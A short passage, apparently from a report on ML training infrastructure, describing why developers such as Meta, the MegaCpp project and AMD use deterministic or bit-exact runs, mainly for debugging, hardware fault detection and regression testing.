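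Others use determinism more selectively. Meta runs a small deterministic job on each server to find faulty chips. MegaCpp's *Determinism and bit-exact runs* describes keeping a separate bitwise mode for small, targeted runs, though as a project blog it is weaker evidence of general practice. In production, the project lets NVIDIA's libraries use faster methods that can add numbers in a different order from one launch to the next.

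None of these accounts describes the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers who explain why they want determinism mostly mention debugging, testing new code and finding faulty hardware. For example, AMD's guide lists diagnosing runs that diverge, validating optimizations and testing for regressions. These uses need only short replays on the developer's own machines, so they can justify a slowdown of a few percent even if no one ever removes a poisoned batch.
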